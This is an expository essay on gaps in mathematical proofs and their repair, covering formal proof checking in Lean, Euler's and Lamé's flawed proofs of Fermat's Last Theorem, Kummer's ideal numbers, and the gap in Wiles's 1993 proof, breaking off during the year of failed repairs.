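# Gaps in Mathematical Proofs, Their Repair, and Trust in Proofs Produced by AI

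## What is a gap in a proof, and what does a formal proof add?

A mathematical proof is an argument that derives a statement, the theorem, from assumptions and earlier results. A gap is a step that the argument does not justify, whether or not the step is true. Mathematicians have announced, published and taught proofs with gaps, sometimes for years before anyone noticed. A repair is a later argument that proves the theorem by filling the gap or avoiding it. The best-known repair is to the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, learned that it had a gap, and closed the gap with Richard Taylor in 1994. In other cases, the theorem turned out to be false or the gap led to a dispute.

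AI systems now write proofs too. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers that its models had produced. About 45% of them came with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, according to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the papers that had no Lean code, because of a sign error. A paper in prose and a file of Lean code are both called proofs, but they give a reader different reasons to believe the theorem.

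### Informal proofs

Proofs in journals and textbooks mix ordinary language with symbols and leave many steps to the reader. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (DeDeo and Duede, 2026) follows the usual convention and calls these informal proofs. An informal proof can still be careful. An author writing for experts omits what they can reconstruct, and cites earlier theorems instead of spending pages proving them again. Some published papers omit whole proofs. One on the topology of digital images, which Wiedijk discusses in *The De Bruijn Factor*, leaves several statements at its end unproved and introduces them with the words "The following facts are easily derived."

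This works because the reader challenges the proof. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman uses the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes's description of a proof as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic who concedes only when compelled. In a written proof the skeptic is mostly imaginary, so the author has to guess which steps a trained reader would challenge. A gap can appear wherever the author guesses wrong, or wherever the author and the readers overlook the same problem.

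A short example is the proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, meaning that no fraction of whole numbers equals it. The version in Hardy and Wright's textbook *An Introduction to the Theory of Numbers* goes, in substance, like this:

> Suppose √2 is a fraction. Then a² = 2b² for some integers a and b with no common factor. So a² is even, which makes a even. Let a = 2c. Then 4c² = 2b², so b² = 2c², and b is also even. This contradicts the assumption that a and b have no common factor.

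Any mathematician would accept this proof, but a computer cannot check it as it stands. Wiedijk's *The Seventeen Provers of the World* gives one reason, which is that the proof does not have enough detail. The collection therefore also includes a fuller prose version by Henk Barendregt, which justifies the step from a² to a (odd numbers have odd squares).

### Formal proofs

A formal proof is written in a language with a fixed grammar. It starts from axioms, which are statements the system accepts without proof, and each new line must follow from earlier ones by a fixed inference rule. For example, one common rule lets the writer add "Q" after establishing "P" and "if P then Q". The writer cannot justify a step by saying that it is clearly true.

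*Mathematics and the formal turn* (Avigad, 2023) traces the idea of formal proof to Ernst Zermelo's 1908 axioms for set theory and to Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*. In 1931 Kurt Gödel wrote that such systems captured all the methods of proof then in use. Almost nobody wanted to write formal proofs by hand, because they take an enormous number of steps. Around 1970 computer scientists began building proof assistants, programs in which people write formal proofs for the computer to check. Examples include Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL Light. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) calls Lean the most popular among mathematicians.

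Few users write out the elementary steps. In Lean, a user states a theorem as the goal, then gives commands called tactics that transform it until nothing remains to prove. Some tactics do simple algebra and others run long searches. Because tactics are complicated programs that may have faults, a much smaller program, the kernel, does the final check. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the kernel as the small trusted component around which Lean's developers built the rest. A faulty tactic can waste the user's time, but it cannot by itself get a false theorem past the kernel. Only a fault in the kernel, called a soundness bug, could let one through.

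Designers have built kernels in two ways. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, favors the older one, due to Robin Milner, in which the programming language ensures that only the inference rules can create an object of type "theorem". Lean instead stores a complete record of each proof, called a proof object, which the kernel checks and other programs can check again. Paulson thinks these records aren't worth the memory they use, while Breitner recommends exporting them and running several independent checkers.

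As for the axioms, *My First Lean 4 Proof the Irrationality of Sqrt 2* (2026), a tutorial, reproduces Lean's own report for its example. The report lists three:

- propositional extensionality, under which two statements that imply each other count as equal;
- the axiom of choice, which lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection;
- quotient soundness, which makes objects equal once a proof has grouped them together as equivalent.

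Lean's logic also has built-in rules, but the report is useful in practice because it lists any unproved statement the proof assumes, alongside the usual three axioms.

Proving everything from the axioms each time would be impractical, so proof assistants come with libraries. Lean's is Mathlib, which its community writes and reviews. According to Hales, it has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, in 2.5 million lines of code from more than 700 contributors. A user who needs a standard inequality can cite it from Mathlib, much as a mathematician would cite a textbook, but the kernel has also checked the cited theorem, in exactly the form the new proof uses.

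### The square root of 2, step by step

In *Ten Formal Proof Sketches*, Wiedijk sets Hardy and Wright's prose proof beside a complete proof in Mizar, an older proof assistant whose language resembles mathematical English. The table pairs each step in the prose with what the Mizar proof has to supply.

| Move in the prose | What the formal proof has to supply |
|---|---|
| If √2 is a fraction, then a² = 2b² with no common factor | A fraction in lowest terms exists; b is not 0, so b² is not 0; the square of √2 is 2, by the definition of a square root; (a/b)² = a²/b²; multiplying both sides by b² is legitimate |
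| a² is even, so a is even | "Even" means "twice an integer", and 2b² has that form; a library theorem turns an even square into an even number |
| Put a = 2c; then b² = 2c² | The definition of "even" provides such a c; (2c)² = 4c²; 4c² = 2(2c²); cancelling the 2 is legitimate |
| b is even too, a contradiction | The same library theorem applies to b; 2 divides a and b, so it divides their greatest common divisor; that divisor is 1; 2 does not divide 1 |

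The formal proof cites more than a dozen definitions and theorems from the library. Most of them are trivial, and the textbook can reasonably omit them. Only the step from "a² is even" to "a is even" needs an argument. If a were odd, say a = 2k + 1, then a² would be 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, which is odd.

Writing the proof in Lean reveals another omission, the conversion between types of number. In Lean the natural numbers, integers, rationals and reals are separate types, and √2 is a real number while a and b are whole numbers. *Irrationality of √2*, an online collection of Lean proofs, has a separate theorem for passing from a rational number to whole numbers. Its proof takes a rational number r whose square is 2, writes r as numerator over denominator, clears the denominator, and takes absolute values because the numerator might be negative. Hardy and Wright do this in half a sentence. Richard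 (2025), in *Feedback on proof of Irrational √2*, a newcomer's post on the Lean forum, spends most of the main theorem on such conversions and asks whether fewer would suffice. In Richard's revised version, the step about even squares shrank to one line that cites Mathlib. Another user pointed out that Mathlib already has the whole theorem, so a proof that needs the irrationality of √2 can cite it.

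### Four kinds of flaw

"The proof has a gap" can mean very different things for the theorem. At least four situations need separating. (A lemma, in what follows, is an intermediate statement that an author proves on the way to the theorem.)

- An omitted but routine step: Hardy and Wright pass from "a² is even" to "a is even" without giving a reason, and the reason takes one line.
- A false lemma under a true theorem: a botched version of Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime multiplies all the numbers up to a supposed largest prime N, adds 1, and declares the result prime, but N = 5 gives 121, which is 11 × 11.
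- A false theorem: the prose above, with 4 in place of 2 and "multiple of 4" in place of "even", "proves" that √4 is irrational, although √4 is 2.
- A cited result that nobody had properly proved: for some twenty years mathematicians cited the classification of finite simple groups, the list of the building blocks of all finite groups, before Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published a proof of one large missing case in 2004.

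The botched proof about primes comes from DeDeo and Duede and is easy to repair. The proof doesn't need 121 to be prime, only to have a prime factor larger than 5, which it must because no number from 2 to 5 divides it. The same reasoning works for every N. Sometimes the better repair is a different proof. For √2, one of the alternatives in *Irrationality of √2* counts how often 2 occurs as a factor on each side of a² = 2b². The count is even on the left and odd on the right, which is impossible. Someone who no longer trusted Hardy and Wright's argument could therefore still accept the theorem.

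The argument for √4 has no such repair. The steps "a² is even, so a is even" and "a² is a multiple of 4, so a is a multiple of 4" have the same form and seem equally obvious, but the second is false, since a = 2 is a counterexample. This similarity should worry a reader. A referee who finds an unexplained step knows only that an explanation is missing. Somebody has to try to write the explanation down to find out whether one line fills the gap or the theorem fails.

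A proof assistant forces the user to make that attempt every time. The user can cite a library theorem for the step about even numbers, but will find no theorem or tactic that proves the step about multiples of 4. The missing case in the classification would have been just as hard to overlook, because a user who needs a result that the library lacks must prove it or state it explicitly as an assumption. The main benefit of a formal proof is that it shifts the burden of noticing gaps from the reader to the author, though a person still has to judge whether the formal statement is the theorem that the author meant.

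### How much longer is a formal proof?

A formal proof is longer than the informal proof it translates. N. G. de Bruijn, who started the early proof-checking project Automath, spoke of a "loss factor" in translating ordinary mathematics for a computer. Wiedijk renamed it the de Bruijn factor and defined it as the size of the formal text divided by the size of the informal original. In *The De Bruijn Factor*, Wiedijk compresses both files first so that long variable names and blank space don't distort the comparison. For Edmund Landau's *Grundlagen der Analysis*, a book that carefully builds up the number systems, the compressed prose takes 42 kilobytes and the compressed Automath translation takes 155, a factor of 3.7.

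Wiedijk's other measurements, on the web page *The "de Bruijn factor"*, run from 0.44 to 8.8 and cluster around four. Wiedijk suspects that people pick material that suits their system, which may partly explain the clustering. *Irrationality and Transcendence Criteria for Infinite Series in Isabelle/HOL* (2021) gives higher rough estimates, of 13 to 25, for three formalizations. It bases these on line counts and attributes them to the many intermediate arguments that the original papers had left implicit. Koutsoukou-Argyraki and Paulson (2026), in *A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL*, got a factor below 1. They had already formalized the background theory in an earlier project, and Isabelle's automation found many of the small steps for them.

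So the factor is at best a crude measure of how much the original author left out, because it also depends on what the library contains and how much the software can do unaided. Page counts are an even poorer guide to the length of a formal proof. In *FormaTheoria* (2026), a project to formalize the literature on finite simple groups, two sections of one page each needed 5,034 and 103,572 lines of Lean. A long formal proof also doesn't show that the prose was defective. When Thomas Bloom and Bhavik Mehta used Lean to check Bloom's theorem on sums of unit fractions, the proof itself took 9,255 lines. According to *On a density conjecture about unit fractions* (2021), some of the most tedious work went into estimates for large numbers that any mature reader would see after a moment's thought.

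Formalization is the work of turning informal mathematics into statements and proofs that a proof assistant accepts. Until recently, people did nearly all of it by hand. Hales's own project, a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on the densest packing of equal spheres, took about 20 work-years and some 500,000 lines. In autoformalization, an AI system reads the paper and writes the formal proof. In one such project, *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), roughly 240 lines of a detailed prose outline became roughly 650 lines of Lean. Short algebraic arguments grew only a little, while those that needed new supporting lemmas could grow tenfold. Hales considers autoformalization a practical reality as of 2026. The largest example in Hales's account is a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that the AI company Anthropic announced on September 4, 2026, with 13 million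 lines of Lean generated in 11 days.

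## What went wrong in the proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem by Euler and Lamé?

Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem behind those 13 million lines of Lean, is the claim that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. For n = 2 there are infinitely many solutions, such as 3² + 4² = 5². Pierre de Fermat wrote the claim in the margin of a book in the 1630s and added that the margin was too small for the proof, but he never published one.

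We only need to prove the theorem when n is 4 or an odd prime. McLarty explains in *Fermat's Last Theorem* that a solution for exponent 15, for example, would also be a solution for exponent 3, because x¹⁵ = (x⁵)³. Fermat proved the case n = 4. No one proved the theorem for all odd primes until the 1990s, when Wiles did so with a single proof. Leonhard Euler had published a proof for exponent 3 in 1770, and in 1847 Gabriel Lamé had announced one for every exponent. Both men introduced new kinds of numbers and assumed that these factorize the way whole numbers do.

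### Euler's proof for exponent 3

Euler used Fermat's method of infinite descent. From any solution, he constructed another in smaller numbers. Repeating this would give an endless decreasing sequence of positive whole numbers, which is impossible, so no solution exists.

Robert Langlands goes through the proof in his lecture notes *The Practice of Mathematics*. Suppose x³ + y³ = z³, where no two of the numbers have a common factor. Exactly one of them is even, and we can assume it is z by moving terms across the equals sign, which may make some of the numbers negative. The main case then runs as follows.

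1. Let p = (x + y)/2 and q = (x − y)/2. Then z³ = 2p(p² + 3q²).
2. If 3 does not divide p, then 2p and p² + 3q² have no common factor. Their product is a cube, so each of them is a cube.
3. Since p² + 3q² is a cube, there are whole numbers t and u with p + q√−3 = (t + u√−3)³.
4. Multiplying this out gives 2p = 2t(t − 3u)(t + 3u). These three factors have no common factor and their product is a cube, so each is a cube. But (t − 3u) + (t + 3u) = 2t, so two of the cubes add up to the third, and the numbers are smaller than before.

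The case where 3 divides p is similar. The gap is in step 3. The number √−3 is imaginary (its square is −3), but one can calculate with it in the usual way. For example, (2 + √−3)³ = −10 + 9√−3. Taking p = −10 and q = 9 gives p² + 3q² = 100 + 243 = 343, which is 7³. Euler showed that whenever p + q√−3 is the cube of t + u√−3, p² + 3q² is the cube of t² + 3u². Step 3 uses the converse, which Euler did not prove.

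The converse is false without some condition on p and q. The number 343 also equals 14² + 3·7², but 14 + 7√−3 is not the cube of any t + u√−3, because the second coefficient of such a cube, 3u(t² − u²), is a multiple of 3. The numbers 14 and 7 have a common factor, but Euler's p and q do not. So Euler needed the lemma that if p and q are coprime (have no common factor) and p² + 3q² is a cube, then p + q√−3 is the cube of a number of the same form.

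There is a tempting argument for it. The number p² + 3q² is the product of p + q√−3 and p − q√−3. With positive whole numbers, if two coprime numbers multiply to a cube, each is a cube. That follows from unique factorization, the fact that a whole number splits into primes in only one way. Each prime occurs in the cube a multiple of three times, and all its occurrences belong to the same factor. But numbers of the form a + b√−3, with a and b whole, do not have unique factorization:

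4 = 2 · 2 = (1 + √−3)(1 − √−3).

None of these factors splits any further within the system, so the argument for the lemma collapses.

### Why Euler's lemma is still true

Unique factorization in this system fails only for even numbers, and Euler's lemma never involves them. If p and q are both odd, then p² + 3q² is divisible by 4 but not by 8, so it cannot be a cube. If one is odd and the other even, p² + 3q² is odd. The gap can be repaired in two ways.

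One repair is to enlarge the system. McLarty describes adding the number (1 + √−3)/2 and its multiples. This number divides 1, just as −1 does, and multiplying it by 2 gives 1 + √−3. The factorizations of 4 as 2 · 2 and (1 + √−3)(1 − √−3) therefore differ only by factors that divide 1, as 2 · 2 and (−2)(−2) do. Langlands uses a version of Euclid's division with remainder to prove that the larger system has unique factorization. The tempting argument therefore works in that system, and because p² + 3q² is odd, a short calculation leads back to a cube of the form Euler wanted.

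The other repair uses only whole numbers, and draws on a paper of Euler's from 1760 about numbers of the form x² + 3y². The product of two such numbers has the same form, usually in two ways:

(a² + 3b²)(c² + 3d²) = (ac + 3bd)² + 3(ad − bc)² = (ac − 3bd)² + 3(ad + bc)².

Langlands uses this identity to count the ways of writing a number as c² + 3d² with c and d positive and coprime. If every prime factor leaves remainder 1 on division by 6, as happens for the cubes in Euler's lemma, the count is 2ᵏ⁻¹, where k is the number of different prime factors. So 343 = 7³ has exactly one such expression, 10² + 3·9², and cubing 2 + √−3 must produce it. The number 91 = 7 · 13 has two, 4² + 3·5² and 8² + 3·3². Cubing 4 + 5√−3 and 8 + 3√−3 gives two different expressions for 91³, and since 91³ has only two, both come from cubing. The same argument works for every cube in the lemma.

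It is less clear how much of this Euler had already proved. Ribenboim (1979), in *B.K. = Before Kummer*, credits the 1760 paper with a rigorous proof that if s is odd and s³ = a² + 3b², with a and b coprime, then s also has the form u² + 3c². This is weaker than the lemma because it does not connect a and b to the cube of u + c√−3. Langlands at first accepted the historian André Weil's view that Euler's earlier theorems filled the gap. He became less sure after working through them, though only details seemed to be missing.

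Langlands had also come across the claim that Adrien-Marie Legendre filled the gap, but Legendre's proof has the same defect. Legendre shows that a number σ has the form f² + 3g² and concludes that cubing f + g√−3 gives back the pair of numbers in the proof. If σ were 91, Legendre might have picked 4 and 5 when the right choice was 8 and 3. According to Ribenboim, nobody explicitly pointed out Euler's gap until 1894, and a thorough analysis did not appear until 1966. The theorem for exponent 3 was never in doubt during that time, but readers who trusted the textbook proof were relying on a step that the book did not justify.

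### Lamé's proof for every exponent

By the 1840s mathematicians had also proved the theorem for exponents 5 and 7. Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet's first proof for 5, in 1825, overlooked one case. Dirichlet then settled that case, and Legendre independently found a complete proof. Lamé proved the theorem for 7 in 1839. Each new exponent took more elaborate algebra, so a method for all of them would have been a great advance.

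Lamé presented one to the Paris Academy of Sciences on March 1, 1847. For an odd prime p, let ζ be a complex number other than 1 whose pth power is 1. Then

xᵖ + yᵖ = (x + y)(x + ζy)(x + ζ²y) ··· (x + ζᵖ⁻¹y).

The factors are cyclotomic integers, the numbers that can be built from whole numbers and powers of ζ by adding and multiplying. For p = 3, these form the enlarged system used to repair Euler's proof. If xᵖ + yᵖ = zᵖ, the product of the factors is a pth power. Lamé argued that when the factors have no common factor, each must be a pth power, and he derived a contradiction by infinite descent. When they had a common factor, he divided it out first.

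Joseph Liouville, whom Lamé had credited with the basic idea, spoke next. *Euclidean Number Fields 1* (Lenstra, 1979) recounts that Liouville said the idea was not new and that Lamé seemed to be assuming unique factorization for these numbers. Liouville asked whether this left a gap to fill. Lamé accepted that the point needed more work but, according to *From Fermat to Wiles* (Kleiner, 2000), still thought the approach was right.

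Liouville raised a second problem, about units, the numbers that divide 1. Even among the ordinary integers, −4 and −9 have no common factor and their product is 6², yet neither is a square. Each is a square times the unit −1. The cyclotomic integers usually have many more units than ±1, including ζ + ζ⁻¹ when p is greater than 3. Lamé's proof relied on divisibility by this number, but a unit divides every cyclotomic integer, so nothing follows from that divisibility. Lenstra concludes that the proof would fail even if unique factorization held.

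For the next few weeks the Academy concentrated on factorization. Pierre Wantzel thought that division with remainder would work in every cyclotomic system, which would have proved that factorization is unique, but his argument relied on a false inequality that he had called easy to check. Augustin-Louis Cauchy found the mistake and spent months on the problem. He got correct results for several small exponents and became convinced that large ones would work too.

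Ernst Kummer, in Breslau, already knew that unique factorization does not hold in general for the complex numbers Lamé used. He said so in a letter to Liouville dated April 28, 1847, which the University of Oxford's *The Quest for Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) gives in English. MacTutor's *Fermat's last theorem* records that Liouville read the letter to the Academy on May 24, and that Kummer had enclosed a paper from 1844 proving the failure.

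Unique factorization first fails at p = 23. The norm of a cyclotomic integer is the whole number obtained by replacing ζ with each of ζ, ζ², ζ³ and so on up to ζᵖ⁻¹, then multiplying the results. If factorization were unique, every prime that leaves remainder 1 on division by p would be the norm of some cyclotomic integer. Kummer showed that for p = 23, the prime 47 = 2 · 23 + 1 is not a norm. Earlier in 1844, he had submitted a manuscript to the Berlin Academy with a supposed proof that all such primes are norms, but he found the error in time to stop its publication.

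Lamé's gap could not be filled because his proof relies on an assumption that is false for exponent 23, although the theorem is true for that exponent. Many amateurs' false proofs still contain the same mistake, according to Quanta Magazine (2017).

### What Kummer saved

Kummer also wrote in his letter that introducing "ideal" numbers could restore unique factorization. Kleiner illustrates the idea with a toy system of only the even numbers. There 100 = 2 · 50 = 10 · 10, and none of 2, 10 and 50 is a product of two even numbers, so factorization is not unique. Adding the missing number 5 turns both products into 2 · 2 · 5 · 5. Kummer added missing factors of this sort to the cyclotomic integers.

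This only partly repairs Lamé's approach. Each factor x + ζʲy now corresponds to the pth power of an ideal number, which may not be an actual cyclotomic integer, and the descent needs one that is. Whether it is available depends on the class number h, a whole number that measures how far the system is from having unique factorization (h = 1 means factorization is unique). The hth power of any ideal number is an actual cyclotomic integer.

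For p = 23 the class number is 3. Suppose the 23rd power of an ideal number is an actual number. Because the class number is 3, its 3rd power is also an actual number, and therefore so is its 24th. Dividing the 24th power by the 23rd shows that the ideal number is itself an actual number. The same reasoning works for every prime p that does not divide its class number, and Kummer called such primes regular. After also dealing with the units, he had a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for every regular prime, including 23, where Lamé's assumption is false. Of the 24 odd primes below 100, only 37, 59 and 67 are not regular. Brasca, Birkbeck and colleagues formally proved the regular case, including the lemma about units, in *A complete formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem for regular primes in Lean* (2025).

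Kummer's repair had problems of its own. Edwards (1975), in *The background of Kummer's proof of Fermat's last theorem for regular primes*, points out that the theory of ideal numbers contained a serious flaw that went uncorrected for ten years. In 1857, Kummer published a memoir meant to cover the three remaining exponents below 100. More than sixty years later, Vandiver (1922), in *On Kummer's Memoir of 1857 Concerning Fermat's Last Theorem*, identified mistakes in the proofs of all four of its main theorems. He described two of the proofs as incomplete and two as inaccurate, and he completed the incomplete ones. In one of the incomplete proofs, Kummer had used a formula he had justified only in a special case, and a second relation without a proof or reference. Vandiver found the general version of the formula in another of Kummer's papers and proved as much of the second relation as the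 theorem needed.

Vandiver published further criteria for the theorem in *On Fermat's last theorem* (1929), and Kleiner reports that by the end of the 1920s Vandiver had settled every prime exponent below 157, including 37, 59 and 67. For decades, mathematicians had credited Kummer with these three cases, although his 1857 memoir did not properly prove them.

Euler and Lamé both applied a rule about whole numbers to a system where nobody had proved it. In Euler's system the rule fails for the number 4, but his lemma is still true. Lamé's assumption would have looked much safer to anyone testing small cases, since unique factorization holds for p = 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. It fails for 23 and, as Kôji Uchida proved in 1971, for every larger prime. Liouville was right to ask about the gap, but reading Lamé's proof more carefully could not have settled whether it was harmless. Settling that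 required Kummer's calculation with 47, just as showing that Euler's gap was harmless required the theory of numbers of the form x² + 3y².

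## What was the gap in Wiles's 1993 proof, and how was it repaired?

Kummer and Vandiver proved Fermat's Last Theorem for one set of exponents after another. Rubin and Silverberg report in *A Report on Wiles' Cambridge Lectures* that computer calculations had reached four million by 1993, but such calculations could not cover infinitely many exponents. On June 23, 1993, Wiles announced in Cambridge, England, that he had a complete proof using elliptic curves. The proof needed an upper bound on the size of a certain group, but the construction meant to give that bound was incomplete. Wiles and Taylor later obtained the bound in another way.

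### From a counterexample to an elliptic curve

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions of an equation y² = f(x), where f is a cubic polynomial with three different roots. Number theorists study such a curve by counting its solutions modulo a prime, which means working only with remainders on division by that prime. Take the curve

y² = x(x + 9)(x − 16).

It has 7 solutions modulo 7 and 15 modulo 11. The convention is to add one extra point "at infinity", which makes 8 and 16, and to subtract the total from the prime plus 1. This gives 7 + 1 − 8 = 0 and 11 + 1 − 16 = −4. Now multiply together t and all the factors (1 − tᵏ)(1 − t³ᵏ)(1 − t⁵ᵏ)(1 − t¹⁵ᵏ) for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The result begins

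t − t² − t³ − t⁴ + t⁵ + t⁶ + 3t⁸ + t⁹ − t¹⁰ − 4t¹¹ + ···

The coefficient of t⁷ is 0 and the coefficient of t¹¹ is −4, matching the curve's values at 7 and 11. The coefficients also match the curve's values at every larger prime.

The series is a modular form, a kind of function with many symmetries. An elliptic curve is modular if some modular form matches its counts in this way for all but finitely many primes. The Taniyama–Shimura conjecture, which grew out of questions Yutaka Taniyama posed in 1955, says that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients is modular.

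The numbers 9 and 16 in the example come from the equation 3² + 4² = 5². In 1985 Gerhard Frey used the same construction for a hypothetical counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. If aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, where n is a prime greater than 3 and a, b and c have no common factor, the Frey curve is y² = x(x + aⁿ)(x − bⁿ). The proof then has three parts.

1. The Frey curve is semistable. This means, roughly, that no prime makes all three roots of the cubic coincide. The roots are 0, −aⁿ and bⁿ, and the differences between them are aⁿ, bⁿ and cⁿ. No prime divides two of these, so at most two roots can coincide. (The prime 2 needs a separate check.)
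2. The Frey curve is not modular. Every modular form has a level, a whole number that is 15 in the example above. Kenneth Ribet proved in 1986 that if the Frey curve were modular, it would lead to a modular form of level 2, and there is no such form of the required kind.
3. Every semistable elliptic curve is modular. Together with the first two parts, this means that the Frey curve cannot exist, and neither can the counterexample.

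The third part was the open problem. Wiles began working on it in the late summer of 1986, as soon as he heard of Ribet's result.

### Comparing R with T

Wiles compared elliptic curves with modular forms through a third kind of object, the Galois representation. The points of an elliptic curve can be added, under a rule that makes any three points on a line add up to zero. If complex coordinates are allowed, exactly nine points P satisfy P + P + P = 0. Their coordinates are roots of polynomials with rational coefficients. Some permutations of such roots preserve addition and multiplication, for example the exchange of √2 and −√2. Each of these permutations rearranges the nine points, and a 2×2 matrix of remainders modulo 3 describes the rearrangement. The matrices together form a Galois representation.

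Points that give zero after nine or 27 additions lead to matrices modulo 9, 27 and so on. Modular forms also have such matrices, and a curve is modular exactly when its matrices modulo all the powers of 3 come from a modular form. Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell had already proved what Wiles needed about the matrices modulo 3, provided those matrices satisfy a condition called irreducibility. Wiles then had to extend the result from matrices modulo 3 to matrices modulo 9, 27 and every higher power of 3.

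In May 1993, a few weeks before the lectures, Wiles found a way to handle curves that fail the condition at 3. He replaced the curve with another semistable curve that has the same matrices modulo 5 and satisfies the condition at 3. The second curve is modular by the argument for 3. The original curve's matrices modulo 5 therefore come from a modular form, and the proof that it is modular can start from 5 instead of 3.

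A lift is a system of matrices modulo all powers of 3 that agrees with the given ones modulo 3, and there can be many. The deformation ring R, an idea of Barry Mazur's, is an algebraic object that encodes all the lifts with certain properties that the elliptic curve's lift is known to have. The Hecke ring T encodes those that come from modular forms. Since every lift in T is also in R, there is a map from R onto T. If the map loses no information, R and T are the same, so all the lifts in R come from modular forms and the elliptic curve is modular.

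In *Modular elliptic curves and Fermat's Last Theorem*, Wiles (1995) dates the turning point of the whole proof to the spring of 1991, when he found that he could test whether R = T by comparing two numbers. Both concern one lift that is already known to be modular. The number for R counts the ways that lift can vary slightly within R. The number for T measures how closely the lift's modular form agrees with other modular forms. The number for R is always at least as large as the number for T, and if they are equal, then R = T.

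A toy model with one parameter shows why this works. Each lift is a multiple of 3, with 0 as the known modular lift and 9 as the only other modular lift. The count for each ring is the product of the distances from 0 to its other lifts, so if R = T, both counts are 9. If R also contained a non-modular lift at 3, its count would be 9 × 3 = 27, while the count for T would still be 9. Proving that the count for R is at most 9 would therefore rule out the extra lift.

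In the real problem, the count for R is the size of a Selmer group. The elements of this group are the possible small variations of the lift that satisfy a condition at every prime. Wiles needed to prove an upper bound on the number of elements.

### What was missing

For this upper bound, Wiles used the method of Euler systems, which Victor Kolyvagin had introduced a few years earlier. An Euler system is an infinite family of related objects, indexed by a large collection of finite sets of primes. Each object gives an equation that every element of the Selmer group must satisfy. With enough equations, only a few elements can satisfy them all.

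In August 1991 Wiles learned that Matthias Flach had constructed the objects for sets containing a single prime. This was enough to prove that multiplying any element of the Selmer group by a certain number, the one that gives the count for T, gives zero. But that does not limit the group's size enough. Suppose the number is 9. The remainders modulo 9 form a group of 9 elements, and multiplying any of them by 9 gives zero. The same is true of pairs of remainders modulo 9, but there are 81 pairs. Wiles needed the first case, and Flach's result could not distinguish it from the second.

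To get the size right, Wiles had to construct matching objects for sets of two, three or more primes. By the autumn of 1992 he believed he had done so, but the gap was in this construction. Faltings (1995), in *The Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by R. Taylor and A. Wiles*, writes that Flach's level of the Euler system existed but the higher levels could not be constructed.

Much of the proof did not rely on those higher levels. The table shows where the proof stood in December 1993, when Wiles made the problem public.

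| Part of the argument | Position in December 1993 |
|---|---|
| A counterexample would give a semistable curve that is not modular | Proved by 1986, mainly by Ribet |
| The matrices modulo 3 come from a modular form, if irreducible | Proved earlier by Langlands and Tunnell |
| The switch from 3 to 5 | Sound, but useful only with the lifting result for both primes |
| An upper bound on the Selmer group would give R = T | Correct, according to Wiles |
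| The upper bound for semistable curves | Missing |
| The upper bound in a special case, related to curves with extra symmetries | Did not need the new Euler system, though nobody had fully checked the proof |

The special case was an advance because mathematicians had previously known of only finitely many essentially different modular elliptic curves, and Rubin and Silverberg used Wiles's result to write down an explicit infinite family. But it did not cover any semistable curves, including the Frey curve, so without the missing bound Wiles had no proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for any exponent that was still open.

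### How the gap came to light

Nick Katz, a Princeton colleague of Wiles and an expert in the relevant mathematics, had two chances to find the gap. He missed it the first time, in early 1993, when Wiles told him about the proof in confidence and presented the Euler system argument in a graduate course. To keep the secret, Wiles called the course "Calculations on Elliptic Curves" and did not say what the calculations were for. Katz recalled in a PBS documentary that the students soon dropped out, leaving him as the only person in the audience.

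The second chance to find the gap came after the announcement, when Wiles submitted a 200-page manuscript to *Inventiones Mathematicae*. The journal's editor divided it among six referees, according to Nautilus' *How Math's Most Famous Proof Nearly Broke* (2015). Katz got the part with the Euler system and read it with the French mathematician Luc Illusie. Katz spent July and August going through it line by line, and e-mailed Wiles about once a day to say that a line seemed wrong or that he did not understand it. Wiles could usually answer, but in late August Katz asked about a step and found two replies in a row unsatisfactory. By the end of September, Wiles had realized that the construction itself was at fault.

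Katz found the gap as a referee after missing it in the lectures, where he had to follow at the speaker's pace. As a referee, he could stop at each line until he had an answer. His question in August showed only that he couldn't follow a step, and Wiles needed another month to see that the step could not be justified as it stood. In an interview for NOVA's *Solving Fermat*, Wiles said that even a mathematician would need two or three months of study to understand the error.

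Very few people could have done this work in 1993, because Wiles did not circulate the manuscript. Other specialists had only the lectures to go on. Many said publicly that they believed the proof, and Mazur said it had "the ring of truth" (Stewart, 1995, *Fermat's Final Fling*). They recognized the strategy, knew where the difficulties lay and had heard which ideas Wiles used to overcome them. This was good evidence that the approach was promising, but weak evidence about the construction of the Euler system, because they had not seen its details.

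In early November 1993, Karl Rubin and Alice Silverberg finished a draft of their survey, *Wiles' proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (Rubin and Silverberg, 1993), based on notes from the lectures. The draft lists the Selmer group in question among those for which an Euler system gives the exact size. In a marginal joke in the style of Fermat, they explain that limited space and their "incomplete understanding" prevent them from giving the details of the construction. Rubin was an authority on Euler systems, and Wiles had used his theorems in the special case that survived, yet Rubin too had accepted the step without being able to check it.

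The published version, retitled *A Report on Wiles' Cambridge Lectures*, describes the equality for the Selmer group as something that Wiles "needs to do". A section that the draft had called "Wiles' proof" of part of Mazur's conjecture became "Wiles' approach". Between the draft and the published version, Wiles had made the gap public in an e-mail of December 6, 1993, which Stewart reproduces. He wrote that the referees had raised several problems and that he had settled most of them. He said the reduction to the Selmer group was correct, but the calculation of the upper bound was "not yet complete as it stands". He expected to finish it soon with the ideas from his lectures.

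### The year of failed repairs

In the autumn of 1993, Wiles thought that any of several simple changes to the construction might work, but each one solved one difficulty and created another. In the PBS documentary, Peter Sarnak, a friend at Princeton, compared this to fitting a carpet in a room too small for it, where flattening one corner makes another pop up. Wiles could not tell whether the proof could be repaired.

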